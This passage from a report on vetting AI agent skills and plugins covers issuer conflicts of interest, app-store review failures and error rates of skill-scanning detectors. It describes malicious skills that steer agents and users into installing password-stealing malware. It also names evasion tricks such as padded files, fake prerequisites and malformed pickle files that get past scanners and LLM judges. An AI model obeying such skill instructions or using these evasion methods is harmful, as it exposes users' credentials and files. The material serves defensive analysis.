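- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

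Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Many auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the difference did not come from better auditors. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most.

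The trial introduced the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment stopped plants from shopping for auditors, and the pool stopped them from controlling the auditor's income. The return visits raised the chance of catching a false report. In the plugin example above, the reviewer approved an unsafe plugin when *p* was 2%. Suppose a marketplace re-examines a random 10% of verdicts and catches 80% of the false ones in that sample. Then *p* rises to about 9.8%, the expected loss rises from $4,000 to about $19,700, and refusal becomes the better choice for the reviewer even if the maker still pays.

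Return visits will work best for narrow claims that someone can test again. A second engineer can measure soot in the same chimney, and a second scanner can examine the same file, but the intentions of a skill's author are harder to measure. A second auditor who asks whether a company "reviews access regularly" may honestly reach a different answer from the first. Gujarat also had a regulator that could order plants to take part. A marketplace has similar power over anyone who wants a listing, so it could charge publishers a flat fee, pool the money and assign reviewers itself.

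### Six possible issuers for AI tools

| Issuer | Conflict of interest | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Wants a large catalogue and may favour popular publishers or its own tools | Publish refusals and missed threats, and let outsiders recheck listed files |
| Security vendor | Wants attention, which rewards alarming findings, and wants to keep the marketplace that displays its name | Test it regularly with hidden samples, both harmless and malicious, and publish the scores |
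| Audit firm | Depends on the maker for fees, or on a software platform for referrals | Random assignment, a central pool and repeat checks |
| Insurer | Cares only about losses that its policies cover, and earns premiums by selling more policies | Extend cover to users whom the tool harms, and publish claims |
| Non-profit | Depends on donors, who may include the makers it judges | Cap each donor's share, publish the accounts and bar donors from decisions about their own tools |
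| Government | Faces lobbying and political pressure, and may want to promote or buy the tools it judges | Publish criteria and reasons, allow appeals and protect officials from dismissal over a verdict |

The marketplace is in the best practical position to issue attestations. It sees every version, can refuse a listing, and does not need the maker to pay for a verdict. It also has a milder conflict of interest than an audit firm, since losing one plugin does it little harm. The conflict is greatest with the few publishers whose departure would hurt the marketplace. Outside scanners can offset this if the marketplace displays all their verdicts, including those it disagrees with.

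A security vendor can miss harmful skills or flag harmless ones. Flagging many harmless skills may make the vendor look vigilant to customers, but it harms the publishers of those skills. Testing the vendor on hidden samples with known answers reveals both kinds of error, whereas counting "threats found" does not.

Unlike most issuers, insurers lose money when a tool they have approved causes a loss. Fire insurers backed the early testing at what became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because faulty wiring was costing them money in claims. The company behind the AIUC-1 standard is doing something similar for AI agents by tying certification to insurance. But an insurer can also protect itself by raising the premium or excluding a risk from the policy, and neither makes the tool safer. Insurers also need a record of past losses to set prices, and that record is still short for agents.

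Non-profit status offers less protection than people assume, as TRUSTe's history shows. Let's Encrypt is a better precedent. It charges websites nothing, so it loses no fee when it refuses a certificate, and it attests only that the applicant controls a domain, which software can check at little cost. A non-profit that reviewed the code of thousands of plugins by hand would need far more money and would depend more on its funders.

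Governments can compel makers to disclose information that no private issuer could demand. They are poorly suited to approving plugins that change every week, but they could license the auditors, run the repeat checks or punish false attestations, as the FTC did. Parties outside the sale can also discipline issuers. Many web certificate authorities take money from the sites they certify, but browser makers can end an authority's business by no longer trusting its certificates.

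If a marketplace or audit firm uses a software platform to prepare the evidence, the platform needs scrutiny too. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to ask whether the auditor designed its own tests, whether it has a business relationship with the platform, and how many clients it audits in a year. The client count is a quick plausibility check, because a small firm can't carefully examine hundreds of companies a year.

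### Liability to people who relied on the verdict

Liability gives an issuer a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on its reputation. If the issuer must pay damages *D* when someone proves a verdict false, the expected cost of a dishonest approval becomes *p*(*L* + *D*). With *p* at 2% and *L* at $200,000, damages would have to exceed $300,000 for the reviewer in the example to refuse a $10,000 fee. When few false verdicts come to light, only very large damages can deter dishonest approvals.

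The law often denies relying parties a claim against the issuer, whose contract is with the maker. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants could be liable for fraud, but not for mere negligence, to lenders whom they had no particular reason to expect. The court feared that liability for negligence would expose an accountant to unlimited claims from strangers over a single careless error. Many American courts have since allowed negligence claims from a limited group of people whom the accountant knew would use the report. That exception is hard to apply to a marketplace badge, which anyone on the internet may read.

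Investors can also sue auditors under securities law, with mixed results. In August 2026, a federal judge in the Northern District of California refused to dismiss investors' claims against KPMG, which had given Silicon Valley Bank's accounts a clean opinion about two weeks before the bank collapsed in 2023. The order, in *In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation* (2026), does not find KPMG liable. By contrast, a magistrate judge in Delaware recommended dismissing a claim against the auditor BDO in February 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. A company that installs a bad plugin has no comparable statute to rely on in most cases. It would also have to prove that the false verdict led to its loss, which the two LiteLLM breaches suggest could be hard.

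A scheme for AI tools could avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the liability into its terms. The issuer would promise to pay a fixed sum to any registered user who installed a version it had approved, if its claim about that version proved false. This suits narrow claims, because a user can prove that the issuer scanned the wrong file, or that a plugin makes a network connection its listing omitted, without a long argument over what "safe" meant. The issuer could also estimate its exposure and insure against it. If the payments were too high, issuers might approve only tools from large, familiar companies or make claims too vague to disprove.

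Such a promise would still not cover some of the people harmed. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm suing on behalf of people who used Mercor's platform, describes a reported theft of several terabytes that may include recorded interviews and facial data. The platform's users did not choose LiteLLM and had no reason to read its audit report. Their compensation would have to come from the companies that held their data, or from an insurance policy that covers outsiders.

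## Reviewing before listing: the record of app and extension stores

Marketplaces are well placed to examine AI tools before listing them. App stores have reviewed phone apps this way since 2008, and their record shows how much such reviews can catch. Researchers have documented many of the failures in detail.

### How a store reviews an app

Review starts with checking who the developer is. Google requires developers on its Play store to verify their identity, so that a real person or company is accountable for each app, and it is extending the rule to Android apps from other sources. An identity check makes it harder for a banned developer to return under another name, but it does not show how an app behaves.

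Automated analysis comes next, because reviewers could not read every submission in full. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes and repeats checks after publication. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company's software looks for malicious patterns, compares apps with one another and flags suspicious changes in updates. Human reviewers can then concentrate on doubtful cases.

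Permission rules limit what an app can do once it passes review. The operating system stops a phone app from reading the user's photos or location until the user agrees. Stores can also reject apps that ask for more access than they need. Google says that in 2025 it stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data.

### What the published figures leave out

Apple's reviewers examined more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22%. The rejections covered 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. Apple also closed 193,000 developer accounts over suspected fraud and refused 138,000 applications to become a developer. Google blocked 1.75 million apps that broke its policies and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

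These numbers count what the stores caught, so they cannot show how much got through. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that the figure was down from 2.36 million in 2024, and that Google credits the fall to deterrence. Deterrence may be the reason, but weaker detection would also lower the count. For example, Google would block about 1.75 million apps if developers submitted 1.9 million bad ones and it caught 92%, missing about 150,000, or if they submitted 2.5 million and it caught 70%, missing 750,000.

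Most rejections also have little to do with malware. Apple cited privacy violations in 443,000 submissions, and copying, spam or misleading content in 371,000. It found hidden or undocumented features in only 22,000.

Apple has removed nearly 59,000 apps that passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed to commit financial fraud. This is the closest thing to a count of errors, but it leaves out the apps that Apple has not found. Estimating those would require rechecking a random sample of listed apps or submitting harmless test apps that break the rules.

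### XcodeGhost and Shlayer

In 2015, thousands of iPhone apps from honest developers contained malicious code. The developers, most of them in China, had built their apps with altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming software. They had downloaded these copies from forums because Apple's version was slow to download in China. The altered Xcode added the malicious code to every app it built, so the developers submitted it unknowingly.

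Apple approved more than 2,500 apps containing code known as XcodeGhost, including WeChat and the Chinese version of Angry Birds 2. According to Intego, Chinese developers raised the alarm in September 2015, and researchers at the technology company Alibaba analysed the code and named it. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* reports that 128 million customers had downloaded the apps, citing internal emails that emerged in a lawsuit six years later. The harm appears to have been small. The code collected details such as the app's name and the type of device, and Apple said it had no sign that anyone had used it maliciously. Checking the developers' identities could not have helped, because the developers were who they said they were.

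Mac programs from outside Apple's store go through a lighter check called notarisation. Tom's Guide's *This dangerous Mac malware was 'approved' by Apple* describes it as an automated screen for malware. Since macOS 10.15, Macs have by default blocked programs that have not passed.

On August 28, 2020, Twitter user Peter Dantini noticed that a website imitating the popular Homebrew project was offering a fake Adobe Flash update that Apple had notarised. The security researcher Patrick Wardle, writing on Objective-See, identified the update as Shlayer, a well-known program that installs unwanted advertising software. The installer kept its harmful part encrypted inside an image file and unpacked that part only when the installer ran, which may explain why Apple's scan missed it.

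Apple revoked the approval the same day. By August 30, the site was offering a nearly identical copy, which Apple had notarised under another developer's name. The new copy was timestamped the afternoon of August 28, so the attackers probably needed only hours to get Apple's approval again.

### Malicious drivers with Microsoft's signature

A driver is a program that connects Windows to a piece of hardware. Many drivers run with the highest privileges on the machine, so modern versions of Windows load these only if Microsoft has signed them. SentinelOne's *Driving Through Defenses* (2022) describes how a developer gets this signature. The developer first buys an extended validation certificate in the company's name and keeps the private key on a physical device. The developer then submits the driver to Microsoft, which tests it for compatibility and signs of malicious intent before signing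 it.

In June 2021, the German security firm G DATA received an alert about a driver called Netfilter. Its staff first suspected a false alarm because Microsoft had signed the file. G DATA's *Microsoft signed a malicious Netfilter rootkit* (2021) reports that the driver secretly redirected internet traffic and the oldest signed sample dated from March.

Criminals who had already broken into a company's network used the drivers disclosed in 2022 to shut down security software so they could launch further attacks, including ransomware. Microsoft (2022) found that several developer accounts had submitted malicious drivers to get its signature. It suspended the accounts and blocked the drivers, but reported the same kind of abuse again in July 2023 (Microsoft, 2023).

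Part of the weakness was that different organizations handled different checks. Exclusive Networks' *I Solemnly Swear My Driver Is Up to No Good*, a repost of research by the security firm Mandiant, points out that Microsoft left the identity check to certificate authorities. They could confirm that a company existed without knowing what it planned to submit. SentinelOne suspected that a supplier was getting drivers signed and selling them to several criminal groups. If so, the paperwork identified at most the supplier, not the people who would use the drivers.

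Microsoft's approval also made the malware more dangerous, because most security products trusted any driver with Microsoft's signature and so scrutinized it less than an unsigned file.

### SparkCat and Urban VPN

The SparkCat trojan searched people's photos for screenshots of the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Kaspersky's *SparkCat trojan stealer infiltrates App Store and Google Play* identified it in 11 apps in Apple's store and 10 in Google's. Some of the apps were built to lure victims, while others were working products such as a food delivery service.

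The permission system worked as designed but gave little protection. The delivery app asked for access to photos when a user opened its customer support chat, where people often need to send a picture. Once the user agreed, the app could read the photos and send any that contained a recovery phrase to the attackers. A permission rule can limit which data an app reads, but it can't ensure that the app uses the data only for the stated purpose.

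Apple said the 11 apps shared code with 89 others it had already rejected or removed, according to Dataconomy's *Kaspersky SparkCat malware is een nachtmerrie voor crypto eigenaren* (2025). Apple had therefore caught many related apps but missed these 11. A year after the stores removed SparkCat, Kaspersky (2026) found a new variant in two apps in Apple's store and one in Google's.

Urban VPN Proxy is a free browser extension that promises private browsing. It had 6 million users in Google's Chrome Web Store and a "Featured" badge, which Google awards only after its staff review an extension. Koi Security found that a version released on July 9, 2025 copied users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI services and sent them to the publisher, which shared them with an affiliated data broker. The copying continued even when the VPN was disconnected. Three sister products did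 the same, and seven of the eight listings across Google's and Microsoft's stores had a "Featured" badge.

Koi Security argues that Google's reviewers either missed the code or saw it and didn't object. But the reviewers may have awarded the badge before the code was added in July. Browsers update extensions automatically, so existing users received the new version. Other extensions have turned malicious years after approval.

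A reviewer could have caught Urban VPN without reading any code. The company stated in its privacy policy that it disclosed AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes", but declared in its store listing that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. Koi Security sells a product that monitors extensions, so it has a commercial reason to stress the failures of store review, but anyone could compare the policy with the listing.

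| Case | Users affected | Time from first known release to discovery | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| XcodeGhost, 2015 | 128 million | Uncertain | Chinese developers and Alibaba |
| Shlayer, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Peter Dantini |
| Netfilter driver, 2021 | Unknown | About three months | G DATA |
| Drivers that disabled security software, 2022 | Unknown | At least ten weeks | SentinelOne, Mandiant and Sophos |
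| SparkCat, 2025 | At least 242,000 downloads from Google's store; unknown for Apple's | At least six months | Kaspersky |
| Urban VPN and sister products, 2025 | More than 8 million | Five months | Koi Security |

The ten weeks for the 2022 drivers run from August 9, when someone uploaded the first known Microsoft-signed sample to VirusTotal, to October 19, when the three firms alerted Microsoft. Kaspersky traced SparkCat's activity back to at least March 2024, and *SparkCat campaign target crypto wallets using OCR to steal recovery phrases* (Paganini, 2025) dates its discovery to late 2024.

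Outsiders found all of these cases, partly because a store rarely publishes details of bad apps it finds itself, so the well-documented failures tend to be the ones it missed. Still, a store that lets outsiders inspect listed software and responds quickly to their reports gains a second layer of review at little cost.

### The Alexa study

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had add-ons called skills years before AI agents did. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021) carried out the first large-scale study of Alexa skills. They collected data on 90,194 skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries, then submitted skills of their own to test the review process.

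Most of an Alexa skill runs on the developer's server, out of Amazon's sight. When a user speaks, Amazon turns the speech into a structured request and sends it to that server, and Alexa reads the server's answer aloud. Before listing a skill, Amazon tested whether it worked as described, followed policy and had a valid privacy link where it needed one. It also checked that the server rejected requests that didn't come from Amazon. Developers had to repeat the process if they changed the skill's settings or the phrases it responded to, but not if they changed the code on the server.

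The researchers opened developer accounts under the names of well-known companies. Amazon published their skills under the names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, and objected only when they tried Philips. The researchers concluded that different employees had vetted the skills by hand and that one of them had spotted the deception. On the page for the fake Ring skill, Amazon linked the developer's name to the real company's products.

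To test changes after approval, the researchers published a trip-planning skill that asked for nothing sensitive. After Amazon approved it, they changed the code on their server so that the skill asked for the user's phone number, supposedly to text the itinerary. Amazon did not review the change. Skills should have needed a formal permission to collect the number, but a second test skill asked for it aloud, and Amazon approved that too. The researchers collected no user data and reported their findings to Amazon.

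These tests show that the attacks were possible, but not that they were common. The researchers also looked for skills that imitated other skills' names to catch users by mistake, and found no substantial malicious use. Other work suggests that Amazon seldom rechecked skills after approving them. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) describes a skill that, more than two years after researchers reported it, still asked for personal data and linked to a pornographic site in place of a privacy policy. The paper argues that certification was effectively voluntary because skills could be changed silently on the server.

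*A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) recommends repeating the review whenever a developer changes the code on the server, and giving reviewers access to that code. Amazon could enforce repeat reviews only if it controlled the server or could detect every change. Otherwise it would rely on developers, including dishonest ones, to report their own changes.

### What review is worth

Stores can miss malicious apps often and still protect people, because review raises an attacker's costs. Suppose each attempt to list a malicious app costs *c* and passes with probability *q*. The attacker then pays *c*/*q* on average for each app that gets through. If the app earns *r* a day and survives for *t* days, the attack is profitable only when *rt* > *c*/*q*. At $200 an attempt and a 10% chance of passing, each success costs $2,000 on average. An app that earns $50 a day would then have to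 survive for more than 40 days to make a profit. It would lose money if the store removed it within a week. If it lasted five months, as Urban VPN's new code did, it would bring in about $7,500.

Identity checks raise *c*, better examination lowers *q*, and quick removal shortens *t*. The Shlayer attackers returned quickly because a new developer account was cheap and the automated scan twice missed nearly the same file. Real attackers learn from each rejection, so their chance of passing rises with each attempt unless the store changes its tests.

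Security firms that exposed the driver failures still defend driver signing. In *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022), Sophos judges that getting a malicious driver signed is much harder than writing one. The criminals it tracked had earlier relied on a flawed driver from a legitimate company and on a certificate stolen from the chipmaker NVIDIA. SentinelOne says compulsory signing held back malicious drivers for years.

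A store also gives defenders one place to remove a bad app. If developers distributed the same app from hundreds of websites, someone would have to find and close each site.

The fairest test would compare how often people get malware from reviewed stores and from other sources. Google reports that its scanner found 27 million new malicious apps outside its store in 2025, but that figure isn't comparable to the 1.75 million apps it blocked, because the first covers malware already in circulation and the second covers submissions that broke any of Google's policies.

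*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) makes a better comparison, using a security company's records from 12 million Android devices in 2019. Google's store accounted for 87% of app installations but only 67% of unwanted ones, a category that includes both malware and nuisance software. Other app markets accounted for 5.7% of installations and just over 10% of unwanted ones. An installation from another market was about 2.3 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google's store, since (10/5.7) ÷ (67/87) ≈ 2.3. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who use each market. Despite its lower rate, Google's store was so large that most unwanted installations still came from it.

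Review can also harm honest developers. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Microsoft's automated account checks suspended driver signing for several respected tools, including the VPN software WireGuard and the encryption program VeraCrypt, without telling their maintainers. Until Microsoft restored the accounts, the maintainers couldn't ship signed drivers, even to fix a security flaw.

### How agent marketplaces differ

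Some lessons from app and extension stores apply directly to a marketplace for agent skills, which can verify publishers, stop them from using other companies' names, and remove bad listings quickly. Skills can also be easier to review than apps, because a short skill in plain language takes minutes to read, while an app arrives as compiled code. But publishing a skill costs almost nothing, and an attacker can use AI to produce new variants in minutes. Because *c* is close to zero, a marketplace has to rely on careful examination and fast removal.

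Agent marketplaces have far less control than Apple over what people install. In most countries, if Apple rejects an app, ordinary iPhone users have no easy way to get it. A developer whose skill is rejected by an agent marketplace can post it on any website, and an agent will load it from there. Employers can restore some of this control by restricting their agents to an approved marketplace.

A mistaken approval can also do more damage with a skill than with an app. SparkCat needed users' permission to read their photos, but a skill usually starts with all of the agent's access, so the reviewer's judgement may be the only protection for the user's files.

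MCP servers share the Alexa problem because their operators can change the servers' responses at any time after a marketplace lists them. Anthropic's ban on add-ons that direct Claude to fetch further instructions helps with skills, but MCP servers exist to return fresh content. A marketplace could call listed servers at random times, from accounts that look like ordinary users', and compare the answers with those it approved. However, a dishonest operator who recognised the test accounts could send them harmless replies. A marketplace that ran the server itself could review each change to the code, but many companies offer MCP servers to connect agents to systems that they would never hand over.

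## Scanning skills, plugins and model files

Agent marketplaces, like app stores, rely heavily on automated scanners. ClawHub started scanning every skill in February 2026, after criminals uploaded many malicious ones.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi, the firm that exposed Urban VPN, describes its audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub in *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting*. The firm found 341 malicious skills and traced 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By February 16, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and the count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

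Most of these skills looked professional and had a plausible purpose, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. A "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program that the user had to install first. On Windows, the helper came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. On a Mac, the user had to copy a script from a web page and paste it into Terminal, the program for typing commands. The script downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

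The skills contained only directions to the malware, so a scanner had to recognise the link or judge the directions. Koi also found six skills that used other methods. Two of them searched a prediction market as advertised, but a line deep in the working code gave the attacker control of the user's machine.

### ClawHub's scanning pipeline

OpenClaw responded with a partnership with VirusTotal. When someone publishes a skill, the process runs as follows:

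1. ClawHub packs the files into an archive in a fixed way, so that the same files always produce the same hash.
2. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database and reuses the earlier AI analysis if there is one.
3. Otherwise it uploads the archive for a new scan. Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool built on Google's Gemini model, reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do.
4. ClawHub approves a "benign" skill, puts a warning on a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one.

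According to Koc, Erichsen and colleagues in *ClawHub Security Signals*, by the end of May ClawHub was checking each skill with three scanners: VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, weighed their results together with information about the skill's origin and gave the final verdict. OpenClaw calls this last step ClawScan.

### What each method inspects

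VirusTotal passes a file to about 70 antivirus engines, which look for the signatures of known malware, and checks web addresses against records of malicious ones. This method rarely flags a harmless skill, but it is weak against anything new. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detector set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated for the study, and 4,000 popular harmless ones. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills and raised four false alarms. It ranked near the bottom on the full set but first on the skills from real attackers. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, so a scanner that recognised one or two campaigns could score very well.

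Fixed-rule scanners search for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads a password file. They take little compute and give the same result every time, but their rules can't cover every way an attacker might phrase an instruction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, counted 632 dangerous features in 157 malicious skills and found 84.2% of them in the written instructions and only 8.5% in executable code.

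A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together and judge whether an action suits the skill's purpose. For example, an agent that connects to a calendar needs the calendar's password, but a calculator doesn't. However, an attacker who writes a skill can write its text to mislead the model.

Another method compares what a skill declares with what it does. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, applied it to 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's marketplace in *Trust No Skill*. The group's software listed the capabilities in each skill's description and those in its code and instructions, using 29 categories such as reading credentials or sending data. The lists differed for 80.0% of skills. An automated classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it sorted to careless developers, so a mismatch alone is a poor sign of malice. Combinations of capabilities,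 such as reading a secret and then sending it out, were a better sign. About 5% of the skills had such combinations, but Unit 42 did not run those skills to confirm that they were attacks.

Liu and colleagues ran 4,287 suspect skills in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, then watched whether the skills sent these anywhere. This gives stronger evidence than reading the files, but it can miss a delayed attack. The researchers stopped each run after 60 seconds, and later found that most of a sample of the skills they had not confirmed as malicious contained triggers that had not fired in that time.

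### Model files that run code

A model file ought to hold only numbers, but Python's pickle format, a common choice, can also hold instructions. It stores a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call almost any function on the machine, including one that starts another program. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, long saved weights this way, so just loading a downloaded model could run a stranger's code.

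Scanners on model hubs read these steps without running them and look for calls that a model shouldn't contain. Hugging Face, the largest hub, displays the results beside the files. According to OpenClaw, VirusTotal also checks files there by hash, a method that finds only files someone has already analysed. Attackers can build a file that the scanner fails to read but Python still runs. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual way and added a deliberate error after the malicious steps, so Python ran those steps before it reached the error.

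For model files, a safe format is a better remedy than scanning. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of their layout, so loading a file runs no code from it. Since 2025, PyTorch has also blocked most function calls by default when it loads a pickle file. Some models still come with their own Python code, which the user must agree to run. Skills can have no such safe format, because their purpose is to give an agent instructions.

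### How often skill detectors are wrong

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. The researchers tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Marketplaces use four of the detectors, and the other two come from independent developers. They ran each detector that needed a language model with three different models. The table gives each detector's results in its best overall configuration.

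| Detector | Method | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Fixed rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security (independent) | Fixed rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules and a language model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Rules and a language model | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | AI agent | 13.9% | 8.5% |
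| skill-vetter (independent) | AI agent | 7.0% | 6.3% |

No marketplace uses skill-vetter, the best of the six. ClawHub's rules look worse here than they are in practice, because the researchers counted only "malicious" verdicts as catches and ClawHub also issues warnings.

Language models helped most with attacks written in ordinary language. On a dataset of such attacks, skill-scanner's rules alone caught 7.5% of the malicious skills, and the rules plus a model caught 96.8%. The models cost between $0.0004 and $0.55 per skill, or $40 to about $55,000 for 100,000 skills. The more expensive setups were no more accurate.

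The researchers then reviewed the errors. Of the findings behind false alarms, 36% concerned access to passwords, keys or local files, usually for an ordinary reason. One skill that makes phone calls for its user was blocked because it sent its access key to the service that had issued it. Other alarms came from chance matches with words such as "system" or "policy". Some detectors also flagged a skill only because they couldn't inspect all of it.

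Fixed rules mostly missed attacks because they failed to recognise them. Detectors that use language models more often recognised the attack but let the skill through anyway, which accounted for 64.3% to 90.4% of their misses. In 92 of its 177 misses, skill-vetter detected the malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill's files contained no code to carry them out. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites were attacks of this kind. In another 19 misses, skill-vetter advised the user to fix the dangerous part before installing but did not reject the skill.

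Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these errors and improved its overall score in eight of nine tests. The exception was on a dataset that had played no part in the earlier work. There, skill-vetter with its best model missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, and the rewritten version missed 114. The 7.0% error rate in the table therefore applies only to the seven datasets it was measured on, and the rate could be much higher for a new kind of attack.

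### Why most flags are wrong

Even if those error rates held everywhere, most of the skills that skill-vetter flagged would be harmless, because malicious skills are rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from two marketplaces, or about 160 in 100,000. Suppose a marketplace with that share of malicious skills ran skill-vetter on 100,000 skills.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
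|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 149 | 6,290 |
| Passed | 11 | 93,550 |
| Total | 160 | 99,840 |

Only 149 of the 6,439 flags (2.3%) are correct. At ten minutes a skill, one person would need about 27 working weeks to check them all. In general, if *b* is the share of skills that are malicious, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

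A pass is more informative. One skill in 625 is malicious before the scan, against roughly one in 8,400 among those that pass.

The example assumes that the error rates would be the same in a real marketplace and that Liu and colleagues' count of malicious skills is about right. They regard 157 as a minimum, since their tests missed some attacks. But Yang and colleagues rechecked those skills and judged only 95 to be clearly malicious. If the count is 95, 1.4% of the scanner's flags would be correct. The share would be far higher during an attack. When 824 of ClawHub's 10,700 skills were malicious, about 55% of the same scanner's flags would have been correct.

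A scanner with a much lower false-alarm rate can do better. *MalSkills* (2026) describes one that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and manual review confirmed that 400 of them were malicious. So 65% of the flags were correct, and about 0.15% of all skills were falsely flagged. The review covered only flagged skills, so it can't show how many malicious ones the scanner missed. Of the 400 malicious skills, 262 came from marketplaces that already did their own scanning.

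ClawHub is far from that level of precision. In the May data from Koc and colleagues, 37.8% of skills were labelled "suspicious" and 0.3% "malicious". OpenClaw intends "suspicious" as advice to review a skill before trusting it, but people who see warnings on more than a third of skills will probably stop reading them.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one skill to get through. If each attempt has a 7.0% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%.

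Real attackers may do better, because anyone can download the four marketplace detectors that Yang and colleagues tested. An attacker can revise a skill until it passes and submit only that version. A detector can also give the same skill a different verdict on a second try. When the researchers ran each detector three times with the same language model, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64.3% of the skills in the hardest dataset, which came from real marketplaces, and skill-vetter did so on 33.3%. On the other datasets, skill-vetter was inconsistent on 11% of skills or fewer.

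However, attackers often don't vary their work. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that they republish the same malicious skill under new names and accounts. A marketplace can stop these copies by comparing each upload with those it has already rejected. The ten attempts are then no longer independent.

### Several scanners together

People usually respond to these figures by suggesting several scanners, since one may catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on how the marketplace combines the results. Suppose it runs two scanners on the same 100,000 skills, both scanners have skill-vetter's error rates, and their errors are independent.

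| Rule | Malicious skills passed | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner only | 11 | 6,290 | 2.3% |
| Flag if either scanner objects | 1 | 12,180 | 1.3% |
| Flag only if both object | 22 | 400 | 26% |

Each rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Real scanners also share blind spots, which makes the second row too optimistic.

ClawHub's three scanners give such different results that neither blocking every skill flagged by any scanner nor blocking only those flagged by all three would work. Koc and colleagues compared the scanners' results on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of them, so blocking all of these would remove more than half the marketplace. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged just 0.69% of the 67,453 skills, and blocking only those would have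 let through at least 192 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious.

The researchers, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, say the scanners disagree because VirusTotal searches for malware, while SkillSpector looks for excessive powers and poor disclosure. They point out that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14. But SkillSpector had no result for the other 192, so that comparison can't show that it overlooks malware. The study also has no human verdicts to compare with, so it can measure how often the scanners disagree but not which of them is right.

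A second stage that checks the first stage's findings is more promising than a vote. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that compares each suspected problem with the evidence in the skill's files before reporting it. This cut the false alarm rate from 33.5% to 4.6%, and the scanner still caught 96.0% of the bad skills. In the marketplace of 100,000 skills, it would still flag about 4,600 harmless ones. A second stage can also discard correct findings, which caused 109 of SkillSpector's misses in Yang and colleagues' tests.

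ClawHub's combined screening has missed familiar attacks. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did, to lead Mac users to password-stealing malware. A third had its malicious text in a file with so much filler that many scanners would skip it. The security firm JFrog had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

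The other two contained no conventional malware. One gave financial advice that steered users to products on which its publisher earned a commission. It took these products from an online list that the publisher could change after review. The other drew agents into a cryptocurrency scheme that enriched its operator. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

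Five skills are too few to estimate ClawHub's miss rate, and Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such threats. Still, the padded file suggests a simple improvement. If a scanner can't read all of a skill, the marketplace can hold it for a human reviewer instead of passing it. Oversized files also caused accidental misses. In 39 of the 66 cases where skill-scanner found no trace of an attack even with a language model's help, the instructions never reached the model because they were too long.

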